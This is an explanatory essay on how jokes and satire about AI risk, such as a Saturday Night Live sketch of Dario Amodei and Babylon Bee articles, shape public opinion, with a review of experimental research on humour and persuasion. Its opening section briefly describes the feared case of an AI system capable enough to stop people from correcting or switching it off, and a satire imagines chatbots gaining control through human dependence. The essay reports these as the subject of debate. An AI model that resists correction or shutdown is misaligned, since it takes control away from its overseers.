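# How humour and satire affect public discussion of AI risk

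## What kinds of jokes are made about AI risk, and who makes them?

Some jokes about AI risk are about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, and others are about the people and companies who argue over that harm. They come from company heads, researchers, critics, professional comedians and anonymous accounts, and in the autumn of 2026 they reached *Saturday Night Live*, an American television comedy show. Some people think the jokes make a grim subject easier to discuss, while others think they make it harder to take seriously.

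### The dispute behind the jokes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though people disagree about the exact definition and about whether AGI already exists. AI risk covers the harms that AI may cause, from errors and misuse today to a loss of human control over powerful systems. The most severe kind is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

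People who think AI could cause a catastrophe usually start from the control problem, which *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes as the difficulty of putting complicated human objectives into code without error. A system with a slightly wrong goal does limited damage while people can still correct it or switch it off. They worry about a system capable enough to stop people from doing so, when nobody has a method that guarantees its goals will suit human beings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and later put the odds of human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The British satirist Andrew Doyle quotes that figure and remarks on how easily people dismiss such statements as doom-mongering.

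Other experts call the idea hype, meaning a claim about a technology's promise or threat that goes beyond the evidence. Bristow and colleagues collect these experts' objections: nobody has explained how AI would actually kill everyone, the probabilities have no data behind them, and talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom faulty or biased systems already harm. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds a commercial motive, since stories of escaping AI generate press and impress investors. In 2024 many critics also thought the technology was weak. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026 undermined that objection, but not the ones about evidence and motive. Some people don't fit either camp. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product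 Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is among them.

### Jokes, satire, ridicule, trolling and memes

On 24 September 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky imagined the head of Burger King announcing that "our burgers have gone rogue again and infected people with e coli". "Rogue" is the usual word for AI that escapes its makers' control, but applied to a burger it sounds like an excuse. The radio host Mark Hurst (2026) shared the joke with listeners four days later in *Let's all ridicule AI*.

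Satire is humour that criticises a person, institution or idea, usually through exaggeration or irony. One example is *Anthropic Boasts They Will Kill Off Humanity Way Before OpenAI*, published by the American satirical news site The Babylon Bee on 14 September 2026. At an invented press conference, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows off benchmarks on which its AI brings down civilisation with about half the computing power that its rival OpenAI's needs. Analysts in the story add that Anthropic's safety training will make the extermination extremely polite.

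Ridicule presents a person or claim as not worth taking seriously. Critics who dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect", a label that Bristow and colleagues record, are ridiculing the claim that such systems could ever be dangerous. Satire and ridicule overlap a good deal, but satire usually contains a criticism that someone could restate plainly and dispute, whereas a label can ridicule a claim without making any such criticism.

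Trolling is posting insincere or provocative remarks to get a reaction. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that AGI had "been achieved internally" and then said he was joking.

In a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, a newsreader who believes giant ants are about to conquer the Earth says that he, for one, welcomes the new insect overlords. The line became a meme, a phrase or image that people copy and alter as it spreads online, and for years people have replaced the ants with computers and robots. *I, for One, Welcome Our Shirt-Folding Overlords*, by the American comedian Michael Ian Black (2026), applies the line to household robots.

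### Who or what the joke is aimed at

A joke's target matters more for public discussion than its form. Most humour about AI risk targets the danger itself, the people who warn of it, the companies that build AI, or the mistakes AI makes.

Jokes about the danger of AI make light of the end of humanity or of human work, and the people who tell them are often frightened. In an essay published in a personal newsletter on 4 December 2026, Black describes a fifteen-minute rant to a friend on the drive home from a poker room. Black had won $960 and half-joked that it hardly mattered, because in ten or twenty years everyone would be dead or the economy would have changed too much for money to be useful. Black mentions both miracle cures and drone swarms, admits to being afraid, and ends by asking readers to hand over their money now.

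Amateurs write this kind of joke too. *AI decides not to take over the world, after all*, in the student newspaper The Skier Scribbler, describes a coalition of chatbots that debates for a day and concludes that conquest is unnecessary because presidents, judges and toy manufacturers already rely on them. The joke implies that people may give up control by becoming dependent on AI, without any uprising.

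A second group of jokes targets people who warn about AI risk, informally called "doomers", an often mocking label for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. In *As the Doomsayers Grin* (Potts, 2026), a mock radio drama posted on a blog on 5 December, a professor discovers that humanity has once again failed to become extinct, and is relieved because he has bought the week's groceries. This is fair comedy about repeated false alarms, but weak evidence against the warnings, because only survivors can tell the joke and they could tell it just as easily the day before a disaster.

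Politicians and rival experts mock the same target as bloggers. President Trump mocked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Truth Social for posing as a perfect little angel, according to 凤凰网's *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider. Jokes also target the forecasts themselves. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of AGI, on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, Diehl rewrites what looks like the same scenario around a company called OpenSlop.

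Satirical news sites and television comedians tend to prefer the companies as targets. So do critics of the industry, since a joke can express their complaint in a line or two. In a Fortune commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. The invented press conference at Anthropic makes the same point by presenting extinction as a product feature. The humour site McSweeney's had already mocked the companies in January 2025 with a piece called "Our Customers Demand Terrible AI Systems".

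Laughing at a joke about AI companies is very weak evidence of what a person believes about the danger of AI. Readers who think AI could kill everyone can laugh at the Anthropic item because they see the companies as reckless, while readers who find that idea absurd can laugh because they see the companies as boasting.

Some satire takes the danger of AI as its premise and also mocks the reasoning of the people building it. In The Babylon Bee's *Oh, Your Intelligent Creations Are Trying To Kill You?* (2026), published on 9 September, a Silicon Valley chief executive is warning staff about hostile AI when he hears a voice from heaven. The voice, apparently that of Jesus, is drily interested to hear that intelligent creations have broken their maker's rules. A local church advises the executive to stop building AI immediately, but he refuses because China might get there first, declaring, "No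 one kills off humanity except for us!"

The last large group of jokes is about AI's mistakes. Anyone who uses a chatbot can collect material, so these jokes appear wherever people post. Counterpoint (2026), in *"AI Armageddon" Edition*, a newsletter issue of 15 September, asked ChatGPT to satirise itself and printed the result with the editors' heckling in brackets. The chatbot admitted to inventing court cases and to placing the capital of France somewhere near Cleveland. It also compared AI companies that ask for regulation to Dr Frankenstein running into the village square to announce that his creature is alive and ask how to kill it. So even a piece about mistakes turned to the companies and the danger. Jokes about mistakes present AI as too stupid to be trusted, which is hard to reconcile with the other jokes' picture of it as too powerful to be stopped.

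### The autumn of 2026

Public discussion of AI risk had declined earlier in the year. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned over what he considered an existential risk. The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) recounts the resignation with some scorn in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. A few days later, according to 凤凰网, Amodei published an essay saying that AI models were fast slipping out of control. He called on the leading companies to slow down together and on governments to regulate them.

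The two Babylon Bee items and the Counterpoint issue appeared between 9 and 15 September. On 26 September, Jane Wickline played Amodei on Weekend Update, the mock news programme within *Saturday Night Live*. The host, Michael Che, kept asking for AI's good points. Wickline's Amodei begged the public to stop the technology he was building, while a second, media-trained personality kept interrupting to tell him to lie. Pearl (2026), in *I Urge You to Urge Others to Watch the 'SNL' Segment*, compared the routine to Gollum arguing with himself in *The Lord of the Rings*, and doubted that the real Amodei is so torn. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of doom predictions, replied to the clip with a row of laughing emojis.

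A week later, Che returned to the subject. Trump had said that AI executives had signed a "morally binding" deal, and Che added, "You know, like the devil," according to the transcript in Christopher (2026), *SNL Weekend Update Does Vicious Posture Joke About Trump*. Humour about AI risk was still appearing in December, when the British site NewsBiscuit ran a cartoon by katipo (2026), *AI Companies Warn, "This is Not a Drill"*, on the 3rd. Black's essay followed on the 4th and Potts's radio drama on the 5th.

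These dozen items are too few to measure how often people joke about AI risk. Because comedy follows the news, AI may have drawn no more jokes than any other big story of the season. Still, within three months the humour appeared on network television, on satirical sites in two countries and in personal newsletters, and much of it drew on the companies' own warnings.

### What a joke might change

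Two journalists drew different conclusions from the Wickline sketch the day after it aired. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live*, took it as a sign that worries about AI had entered the mainstream. Strange (2026), in *SNL Roasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler*, saw it as a sign that the public no longer believed the companies' "AI doom marketing". Strange's only figure, that 24% of Americans use AI daily, doesn't show what they believe. Both journalists could be right, because people can think about AI risk a lot without believing the companies' claims about it.

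A joke about AI risk might change four separate things. The first is how much people notice the subject and think about it. The second is how likely they think harm is, such as whether they put the chance of extinction near Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent or near zero. The third is how serious they think the harm would be, which differs from how likely it is. Someone can be certain that chatbots will keep inventing court cases and not mind much, or think extinction very unlikely but still the worst thing that could happen. The fourth is their willingness to speak or act, for instance by raising a concern at work or signing an open letter.

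These can change independently, and even in opposite directions. Black pays close attention and finds the predictions persuasive, but has so far responded by haranguing a friend and writing a funny essay, whereas Coxon resigned. Amodei's case shows that mockery need not reduce a person's influence much. By the Monday after the sketch, *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) had reported a private White House dinner with Trump. But the head of a large AI company can shrug off mockery more easily than a junior researcher can, so this example does not generalise far.

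Three arguments about the effects of these jokes recur. The trivialisation argument is that humour makes a danger seem less serious and so weakens the case for doing anything about it. The argument from lost context is that a remark that was plainly a joke to its first audience can reach strangers online who take it as a statement of fact or can't tell whether it is one. Defenders of satire argue that it corrects exaggerated predictions by making people notice when a promise or a threat goes beyond the evidence.

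## How can a joke change what people believe?

On *Saturday Night Live*, Michael Che compared the AI executives' "morally binding" deal to a pact with the devil. Viewers who had missed the news learned from the joke that the deal existed, and they also heard that its signatories deserved no trust. For decades researchers have run experiments on whether audiences remember the information in a joke or accept the opinion it expresses, mostly using jokes about politicians, companies and products. The average effect on opinion is small. One likely reason is that a joke can have opposing effects on the same listener, for instance by holding their attention while also giving them an excuse to ignore the point.

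### Getting noticed and getting the joke

The simplest way humour can help persuade people is by getting them to stop scrolling and notice a message. Heiss (2022), in *How Humorous Posts Influence Engagement With Political Posts on Social Media*, notes that people with little interest in politics often come across political posts among funny ones, and that both take mental effort. He cites research in which political humour drew attention and so helped people learn about politics and take part in it, but also findings that the benefit may be limited. Funny advertisements also get more attention than serious ones. This could matter a good deal for AI risk, because a sketch that persuades each viewer no better than a lecture would still change more minds if many more people watched it.

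The listener then has to get the joke. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026) summarises a two-step account in which the listener notices that something doesn't fit and then finds the connection that makes it fit. In Che's joke, "morally binding" sounds like praise for a promise until the devil appears, and the listener has to remember that the devil is also known for making contracts.

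Getting a joke takes a little effort, and some researchers think this uses up effort that would otherwise go into silently raising objections, which they call counter-arguing. Boukes and colleagues (2015), in *At odds*, tested a related idea by comparing satirical items with regular news. Satire absorbed young adults more than it absorbed older people. Absorbed viewers counter-argued less and came away with a worse opinion of the satire's target. But finding the satire funnier improved people's opinion of the target, especially if they already agreed with the satire or knew little about the subject.

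Wickline's impression of Amodei could work in both ways. Viewers absorbed in the sketch may accept without question that Amodei says one thing and thinks another, and those who find it hilarious may end up rather fond of him.

If a joke keeps listeners too busy to object, it may also keep them too busy to think about the argument, and any change in their opinions may not last. Persuasion researchers generally expect opinions to last longer when people have thought about the reasons for them. *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants watched either three satirical videos or three regular news videos on the same topics while the researchers recorded their bodily responses. Satire affected what participants thought and felt and how aroused they were, but it changed their attitudes mainly through positive emotion. That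 result doesn't fit well with the idea that jokes persuade people by keeping them too busy to object.

### Liking the joker and discounting the joke

Humour may also persuade by making people like the speaker, since people tend to accept more from someone they like, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In advertising research, humour makes people like the advertisement and, about half as strongly, the brand. The pooled results give no sign that it makes people like the advertiser more, and they show that it makes the source less credible. A researcher who warns about AI has more to lose from this than a soft-drink company does, because the researcher depends on being believed. However, experiments on funny scientists are a better guide to the researcher's case than advertising studies are.

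How funny people find a joke can also depend on how they already feel about the joker and the target, according to research that Miczo and Zhao describe. According to superiority theory, one of the main theories of humour, people laugh at a joke because it makes them feel superior to its target. If so, jokes about doomers mostly please people who already look down on doomers, and their laughter isn't evidence that the joke persuaded them. Relief theory, which treats laughter as a release of tension, seems to better explain why a frightened writer like Black jokes about drone swarms.

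The best-documented obstacle to persuading people with a joke is message discounting, in which they understand the joke, and may even enjoy it, but set its message aside as "only a joke" when forming an opinion. *More engagement equals more persuasion?* (Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom, 2025) traces the idea to a 2007 article by Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne.

Listeners may discount only part of a joke. Miczo and Zhao cite a 2016 joke by the American talk-show host Conan O'Brien, who said that Donald Trump had dropped to second place in a national poll but was still number one among Germans of the 1930s. A listener can dismiss the comparison and still remember the poll. Similarly, a viewer could dismiss the devil in Che's joke but still remember the deal.

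Droog and Burgers (2024), in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news messages*, show how discounting can cancel out a joke's advantages. Their six experiments, with 3,139 people, compared humorous with non-humorous messages. People found the humorous messages funnier and felt less angry, which increased agreement, but they also discounted the messages more and felt less worried, which reduced it. These effects largely offset each other, so measuring only the final attitudes would have suggested that humour did very little.

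The finding about worry matters most for AI risk. If a joke calms people, and worry helps make a warning persuasive, then making a warning funny weakens it. But the experiments used satirical news, and a threat of extinction may produce a different kind of worry from an ordinary political story. Experiments on climate change and health are closer to the case of AI risk.

Brugman and colleagues ran two experiments, with 679 people in the United States and 675 in the Netherlands. Some participants read an article adapted from The Onion, an American satirical news site, which suggested that McDonald's was advertising healthier food to make money. Others read a neutral report on the same campaign or on sustainable clothing from Adidas. In both countries, people who enjoyed what they read distrusted McDonald's less. Readers also found the satire less meaningful than the regular news, and those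 who found less meaning in an article distrusted McDonald's more. The researchers had expected people who enjoyed the satire, or who found it meaningful, to distrust the company more.

The results of Brugman and colleagues' experiments with an article mocking McDonald's have two possible explanations. People who enjoyed the article may have discounted its criticism as a joke, which is the usual explanation. Or people who saw nothing deep in it may have stopped examining it and absorbed its low opinion of McDonald's without noticing, in which case discounting helps a joke persuade. The experiments can't settle which is right because they did not measure counter-arguing or how hard people thought. They also asked about enjoyment after asking about trust, and could not assign enjoyment at random, so people who were already fond of McDonald's may simply have enjoyed reading about it.

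### Does the discount wear off?

If people remember a joke's point but forget that it was a joke, the point might persuade them later. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks afterwards. The film's influence was greater after nine weeks.

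*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how explanations of the sleeper effect changed. Hovland's group first thought people forgot that the message came from an untrustworthy source. Later tests showed that people could still name the source, so the group proposed that the link between source and message weakens, and people no longer think of the source when they think about the topic. Decades later, Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which people were given a reason to doubt the message either before or after it. The sleeper effect appeared mostly when the reason for doubt came afterwards. They argued that the message and the reason for doubt both lose force with time, but that the reason for doubt loses force faster when it comes last.

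Kumkale and Albarracín then pooled 72 sets of data in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Among people who had received a reason for doubt, persuasion rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. That is tiny, and the opinions of people who had seen no message rose by the same amount. The effect was clearer, at about 0.25 standard deviations, when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about what they had read. A rise of that size would move a person from the middle of a group to above about 60 per cent of it.

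Most comedy about AI doesn't meet those conditions. Readers of The Babylon Bee and viewers of Weekend Update know in advance that they are getting satire. The reason for doubt therefore comes before the message, and that order produced no sleeper effect on average. Altman's Reddit post about AGI fits better, because he said only afterwards that he was joking. But the effect also requires a message that would have persuaded people without the reason for doubt, and his post was a bare assertion, with no argument for readers to remember.

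Those 72 data sets covered messages in general, many of them from unreliable sources or followed by a disclaimer, and jokes may work differently. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018) looked for a sleeper effect in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, which pooled 89 studies of humour and persuasion, and their results did not support one. So there is little evidence that jokes about AI gradually become more persuasive after people have laughed them off, although a few remarks like Altman's might still work this way.

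### How large are the effects?

Walter and colleagues also give the broadest estimate of how much humour persuades people. They report correlations (*r*), which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose 100 people see a funny message, 100 others see a serious one, and half of the 200 are persuaded. If humour made no difference, 50 people in each group would be persuaded. A correlation of 0.1 would mean 55 in the funny group and 45 in the serious one. The table converts Walter and colleagues' pooled results in the same way.

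| Outcome | Correlation with humour | Funny group, out of 100 | Serious group, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 61.5 | 38.5 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 56 | 44 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

The conversion is only an illustration, since many of these experiments asked for ratings on a scale and did not sort people into persuaded and unpersuaded. A difference of 13 people in 100 would be useful to an advertiser running a national campaign, but nobody would notice it in a conversation among friends. Humour accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how persuaded people were.

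Humour had its largest effect on what people knew and its smallest on what they meant to do. For AI risk, that suggests people are more likely to learn from a joke that somebody resigned from Anthropic than to sign an open letter because of it. The effect on what people do may be even smaller than the effect on what they intend, because people don't do everything they tell researchers they will do. A general measure of attitudes can't show whether a joke changed how likely people think a catastrophe is or how bad they think it would be.

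Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. In advertising research, by contrast, people's opinion of a brand keeps improving as the advertisement gets funnier. This may be because humour can distract people from an argument, and an advertisement usually contains less argument than a warning. Walter and colleagues also found that humour related to the message worked better on people who already cared about the subject, so a joke about runaway AI should persuade a worried audience more than an unrelated joke at the start of a talk.

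Burgers and Brugman's (2022) meta-analysis of satirical news, *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, combined 70 studies with 22,969 participants and analysed learning and persuasion separately. It also distinguished comparisons of satire with messages that contain no information on the topic from comparisons with regular news that contains similar information.

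People learned more from satire than from unrelated messages, but no more than from regular news. Satire is therefore a reasonable way to inform people who would otherwise hear nothing about AI risk, but it has no particular advantage for people who read the newspaper. Satire also gave people more positive feelings than regular news did, and made them more likely to dismiss the message as just a joke.

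Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire persuades. According to Brugman and colleagues, the persuasive effect was similar whether satire was compared with a report on the same subject or on a different one, but most of the pooled studies had used only one of these comparisons. When Brugman and colleagues used both in their McDonald's experiments, the result depended on the comparison. In the American experiment, the satire's estimated effect on doubts about the company's commitment to healthy eating was 0.93 compared with a neutral report on McDonald's and −0.02 compared with a report on Adidas. The Dutch figures were 0.65 and −0.11. The researchers suspect that the neutral report widened the gap by making McDonald's look good. If so, the satire itself may have done little to raise doubts about the company.

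Satire about AI companies presents the same difficulty. Readers of the Babylon Bee item on Anthropic might trust the company much less than readers of a friendly report on its safety work, but no less than people who read an unrelated article about shoes.

Researchers call light-hearted satire Horatian and harsh satire Juvenalian, after two Roman poets. *Humor Works in Funny Ways* (LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues, 2014) used cartoons and clips from late-night television to test whether people discount the gentle kind and spend more mental effort on the harsh kind. *From Punchlines to Punches* (Dobmeier, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33 studies with 7,469 people to compare how well the two kinds persuade, and found no general advantage for political satire. That agrees with Burgers and Brugman's weak result, but the two meta-analyses cover much the same field, so they are not fully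 independent.

Averages like these can hide cases in which satire works. Burgers and Brugman found that satire persuaded students more than the general population, and Republicans more than other American voters. It was also more persuasive on television than in print or online, and when it attacked people or organisations. The student result is a reason to expect weaker effects on everyone else. The result about targets fits an experiment by Jazaieri and Rucker, reported in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. They found that satire can harm a person's reputation more than direct criticism does, and linked this harm to audiences seeing the target as less capable of thought and feeling.

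Wickline's sketch met two of these conditions, since it was on television and aimed at a named person. But such satire mainly changes the audience's opinion of its target, so the sketch was more likely to change what viewers thought of Amodei than how likely they thought extinction was.

Audiences also differ in ways that party and age don't capture. Nick Carcioppolo, who studies health communication at the University of Miami, used a statistical method to group people with similar answers and find out who is receptive to funny messages. He concluded that whether humour persuades depends on the audience, according to *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026). A joke that persuades one group and irritates another can have almost no effect on average.

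### What most experiments can't separate

These averages depend on the experiments behind them. In the published version of their review, Miczo and Zhao examined 47 articles on humour in the media and found that most researchers had compared a funny item with an unfunny one. Few had varied the humour itself, for example by testing mild and strong versions of the same joke.

Suppose one group watches Wickline play Amodei in a sketch and another watches a news report about him. If the first group trusts Anthropic less afterwards, the humour may be responsible, but so may the different performer, the harsher accusation or the laughing studio audience. The comparison shows that this sketch had a different effect from this report, but not whether the humour caused the difference, whether a funnier sketch would have had a larger effect, or whether irony works better than slapstick.

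Using existing material makes the problem worse, because researchers can't remove the jokes from a real clip without changing other things too. In an earlier version of the review, 15 of the 34 studies used existing content from traditional media, such as television clips, and only four used material the researchers wrote themselves. Real clips do have the advantage of being the sort of thing people watch.

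Most researchers also asked participants how funny they found the material, but used the answers only to confirm that the funny item was funnier on average. People disagree about what is funny, so some participants counted as having received humour were not amused, and any effect on them must have come from something other than amusement. In the earlier version of the review, only five of the 34 studies measured whether people felt amused or otherwise cheerful afterwards, so it is hard to say that amusement changes beliefs.

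The McDonald's experiments avoided some of these faults. Brugman and colleagues wrote their own articles, gave them the same structure and similar lengths, and asked readers how funny and how critical each one was. But only the satirical article criticised the company, so the criticism alone may have caused the extra distrust. Brugman and colleagues recommend adding an equally critical serious article.

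A fair test of the Babylon Bee's item on Anthropic would use three groups. One would read the item, another would read a serious column making the same accusation, that Anthropic uses extinction as a sales pitch, and a third would read a funny piece about the company that accused it of nothing. If the item and the column lowered trust equally, the accusation would be responsible for the drop, and the joke would only help it reach more people.

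## Does joking about a catastrophe make people take it less seriously?

The trivialisation argument is that laughing about a danger makes it seem less serious, even when the real target of the joke is a company. For example, readers of The Babylon Bee's invented press conference may think less of Anthropic afterwards, but they have also been laughing at the end of the human race. Experiments on climate change and health give the argument some support, chiefly when the joke is about the danger itself. In other experiments, comedians made viewers more certain that a danger was real.

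### Why laughter might weaken a warning

According to one theory of humour, people laugh at harmless violations, which are things that are wrong or alarming but do no damage. A man who slips on ice is funny if he gets up again. *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals* (Skurka, Eng and Oliver, 2022) lists this theory alongside the superiority and relief theories. If it is right, anyone who laughs at a joke about AI exterminating humanity has, for that moment, treated the threat as harmless. Other people who hear the laughter may take it as a sign that there is nothing to fear. When a reporter at a White House briefing in 2023 asked about a warning that AI would kill everyone, people in the room laughed, and a viewer with no opinion on the matter could easily have concluded that the question was silly.

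Laughter also relieves worry, and worry motivates people to act. Someone who lies awake over AI may eventually write to a politician or change jobs, partly to stop feeling that way. A good sketch can make the same person feel better in five minutes without doing either. People who encounter the subject mostly in sketches and films may also come to think of it as entertainment, so that a researcher warning about AI on the news just reminds them of a comedian like Jane Wickline.

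Message discounting doesn't prevent any of this. A viewer can dismiss everything Wickline's Amodei said as only a joke and still come away feeling that AI risk is the sort of thing people joke about.

The most direct evidence that joking about a problem makes people take it less seriously comes from public service announcements. In *Not a Problem*, McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) reasoned that people associate humour with situations that aren't serious. In their first study, people who watched a funny announcement judged a social issue less important to solve than people who watched a matched serious one. In their second, conducted with a charity that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health, funny announcements did less than a serious one to get people to look for information. Measuring whether people look for information is a better test than asking them what they intend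 to do.

But McGraw and colleagues compared funny announcements with serious ones, not with silence. A joke can be less effective than a serious warning and still leave people more concerned than they were before. It is a much more serious criticism to say that a joke leaves people less concerned than if they had heard nothing. People who complain that a joke trivialises AI risk don't always say which criticism they mean, and the evidence for each is different.

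### People who avoid frightening news

Defenders of comedy reply that joking about AI risk should usually be compared with saying nothing about it, because most people who watch a sketch about AI would not otherwise have read a report on it. National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire*, an article by the communication researchers Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight, cites a 2016 poll in which nearly one in ten Americans said they learned about science from late-night television. *Assumptions About Science in Satirical News and Late-Night Comedy* (Feldman, 2017) describes a 2008 national survey in which viewers of two satirical news programmes, *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*, paid more attention than other people to news about science and global warming. The link was strongest among people with the least formal education. A survey like this can't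 show whether the programmes increased viewers' attention, because people who already followed such news may have been more likely to watch.

Wide reach can make up for a joke being less persuasive than a serious warning, but it makes the harm worse if the joke lowers concern. Suppose a serious documentary raises concern about AI by 0.3 standard deviations in each of one million viewers, and a sketch raises it by 0.1 in each of five million. The sketch adds more concern in total. If it instead lowers concern by 0.1 per viewer, the total harm is five times what it would have been with the documentary's audience.

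Comedy may also suit people who avoid the news because it frightens them too much. John Cook, a climate communication researcher at the University of Melbourne, says in Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar* that unrelieved gloom can paralyse people, but that offering only hopeful and humorous solutions leaves them without urgency. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but the same joke could plausibly steady one listener and remove another's new, mild concern.

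### What climate comedy did to its viewers

Climate change is the best-studied grave risk that comedians joke about. *Climate as Comedy* (Brewer and McKnight, 2015) reports an experiment from spring 2013 in which 424 students, almost all aged 18 to 24, each watched a one-minute video. Some watched Jon Stewart of *The Daily Show* mock the story of a sceptical physicist who took money from oil billionaires, re-examined the climate data and found that the warming was real. Others watched Stephen Colbert tell much the same story in character as a conservative talk-show host. A control group watched a clip from *Finding Bigfoot*.

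Everyone then rated how sure they were that global warming was happening, from 1 to 9. The control group averaged 6.32, Stewart's viewers 6.91 and Colbert's 6.83. The differences from the control group were 0.30 and 0.26 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. They did not depend on whether viewers were liberal or conservative.

This is evidence against the idea that comedy about a danger is always worse than silence. It is weaker evidence on trivialisation than it looks, because the students rated whether warming was happening, not how bad it would be. A person can become surer that a danger exists and less bothered by it. The experiment also had no serious version of the clip for comparison. With 125 people in the control group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about a third of a standard deviation or more. Effects found in experiments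 of that size tend to be overestimated.

In 2014 John Oliver, the host of *Last Week Tonight*, staged what he called a "statistically representative climate change debate". Three people who doubted that humans were warming the planet faced 97 who accepted it, most of them in lab coats, and Oliver shouted that he couldn't hear the doubters "over the weight of scientific evidence". In *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), Brewer and McKnight randomly assigned 288 people to watch either this segment or one of Oliver's on internet regulation. Both groups watched Oliver tell jokes, which helps isolate the effect of the climate segment's content.

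Viewers of the climate segment scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on belief in global warming than people who hadn't seen it, and 0.44 higher on belief that most scientists accept it. The difference in perceived scientific agreement was largest among people with little interest in the environment. At the lowest level of interest, the predicted score was 5.87 out of 7 with the segment and 4.48 without it, while at the highest level the segment made almost no difference. This fits fairly well with the argument that humour reaches people who don't usually follow an issue.

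However, the result for viewers' own beliefs is fragile. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded 15 people from the climate group who had misidentified Oliver's opinion. They also asked their questions straight after the video, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing trivialisation in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* because they asked about risk. They randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informational video about climate change, or an unrelated video. The frightening and funny videos both made people more willing to take part in climate activism than the unrelated one did, but only the frightening video directly raised their perception of the risk. These results suggest that a joke could make people more willing to act without making the danger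 seem greater, roughly the reverse of what the trivialisation argument predicts.

Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, published their plan and then repeated the 2018 experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar sample. Neither fear nor humour had its original overall effect, but the funny video did again raise perceived risk among people aged 18 to 21 and not among older participants. The replication gives no reason to prefer fear to jokes, and it weakens the 2018 experiment as evidence for either side.

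Skurka, Eng and Oliver ran a larger experiment with a more varied sample of 1,507 American adults, split about evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some watched beautiful footage of mountains and waterfalls set to uplifting music. Others watched the same footage with a comedian's voice-over in which a sinkhole boasted about how dangerous it was, followed by the words "Earth is hilarious. Let's keep it that way" and a call to act. A control group watched travel tips or factory footage.

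Compared with the control group, people who saw the funny version were slightly more certain that climate change was happening and saw it as slightly riskier, by roughly 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations. They were not reliably more willing to support climate policies, join in activism or change their own habits. The uplifting version raised all five measures. The researchers also gave people a link to learn more about protecting the environment, but only 23 of the 1,507 clicked it, too few to compare the groups.

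In *Kimmel on Climate*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi (2019) tested the effect of humour by editing a monologue by the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel into versions with and without jokes and with and without indignation. More than 1,200 people took part, according to Inverse, an American science and culture site. The version with jokes and no indignation reduced viewers' anger about climate change, and they rated it less informative. Leaving out the humour also helped to narrow the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how risky they thought climate change was. Droog and Burgers also found that humour lowers anger, in experiments on other subjects, so this part of the trivialisation argument looks fairly well supported. It is harder to say whether less anger means less action.

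### Jokes about the danger and jokes about people

Stewart and Oliver mocked people who doubted climate science, not disasters such as floods. That may be why their viewers came away more convinced, and it means their success is limited evidence about the effect of jokes about the catastrophe itself.

Feldman describes an experiment in which a television sitcom's jokes about a health issue made viewers think the issue less serious, while the amount of humour in general did not. The jokes also moved some viewers' attitudes in the opposite direction from the one intended. In her own analysis of climate segments on *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*, Feldman found that more than a third contained a statement that made light of the consequences, treated the problem as easy to solve or welcomed it. The hosts nearly always meant these statements ironically, but she cites research suggesting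 that viewers' attitudes may follow what a satirist says outright more closely than what he implies. She suggests, as an idea to test, that the best jokes about a scientific issue may be about how politicians and the media respond to it.

If this applies to AI, the trivialisation argument would be strongest against jokes like those in Michael Ian Black's essay, which makes fun of drone swarms, and weakest against The Babylon Bee's press conference, which mocks Anthropic's pride in its product. Black does admit to being afraid, though, and Feldman mentions moments of plain sincerity as a way for satirists to show that they are serious.

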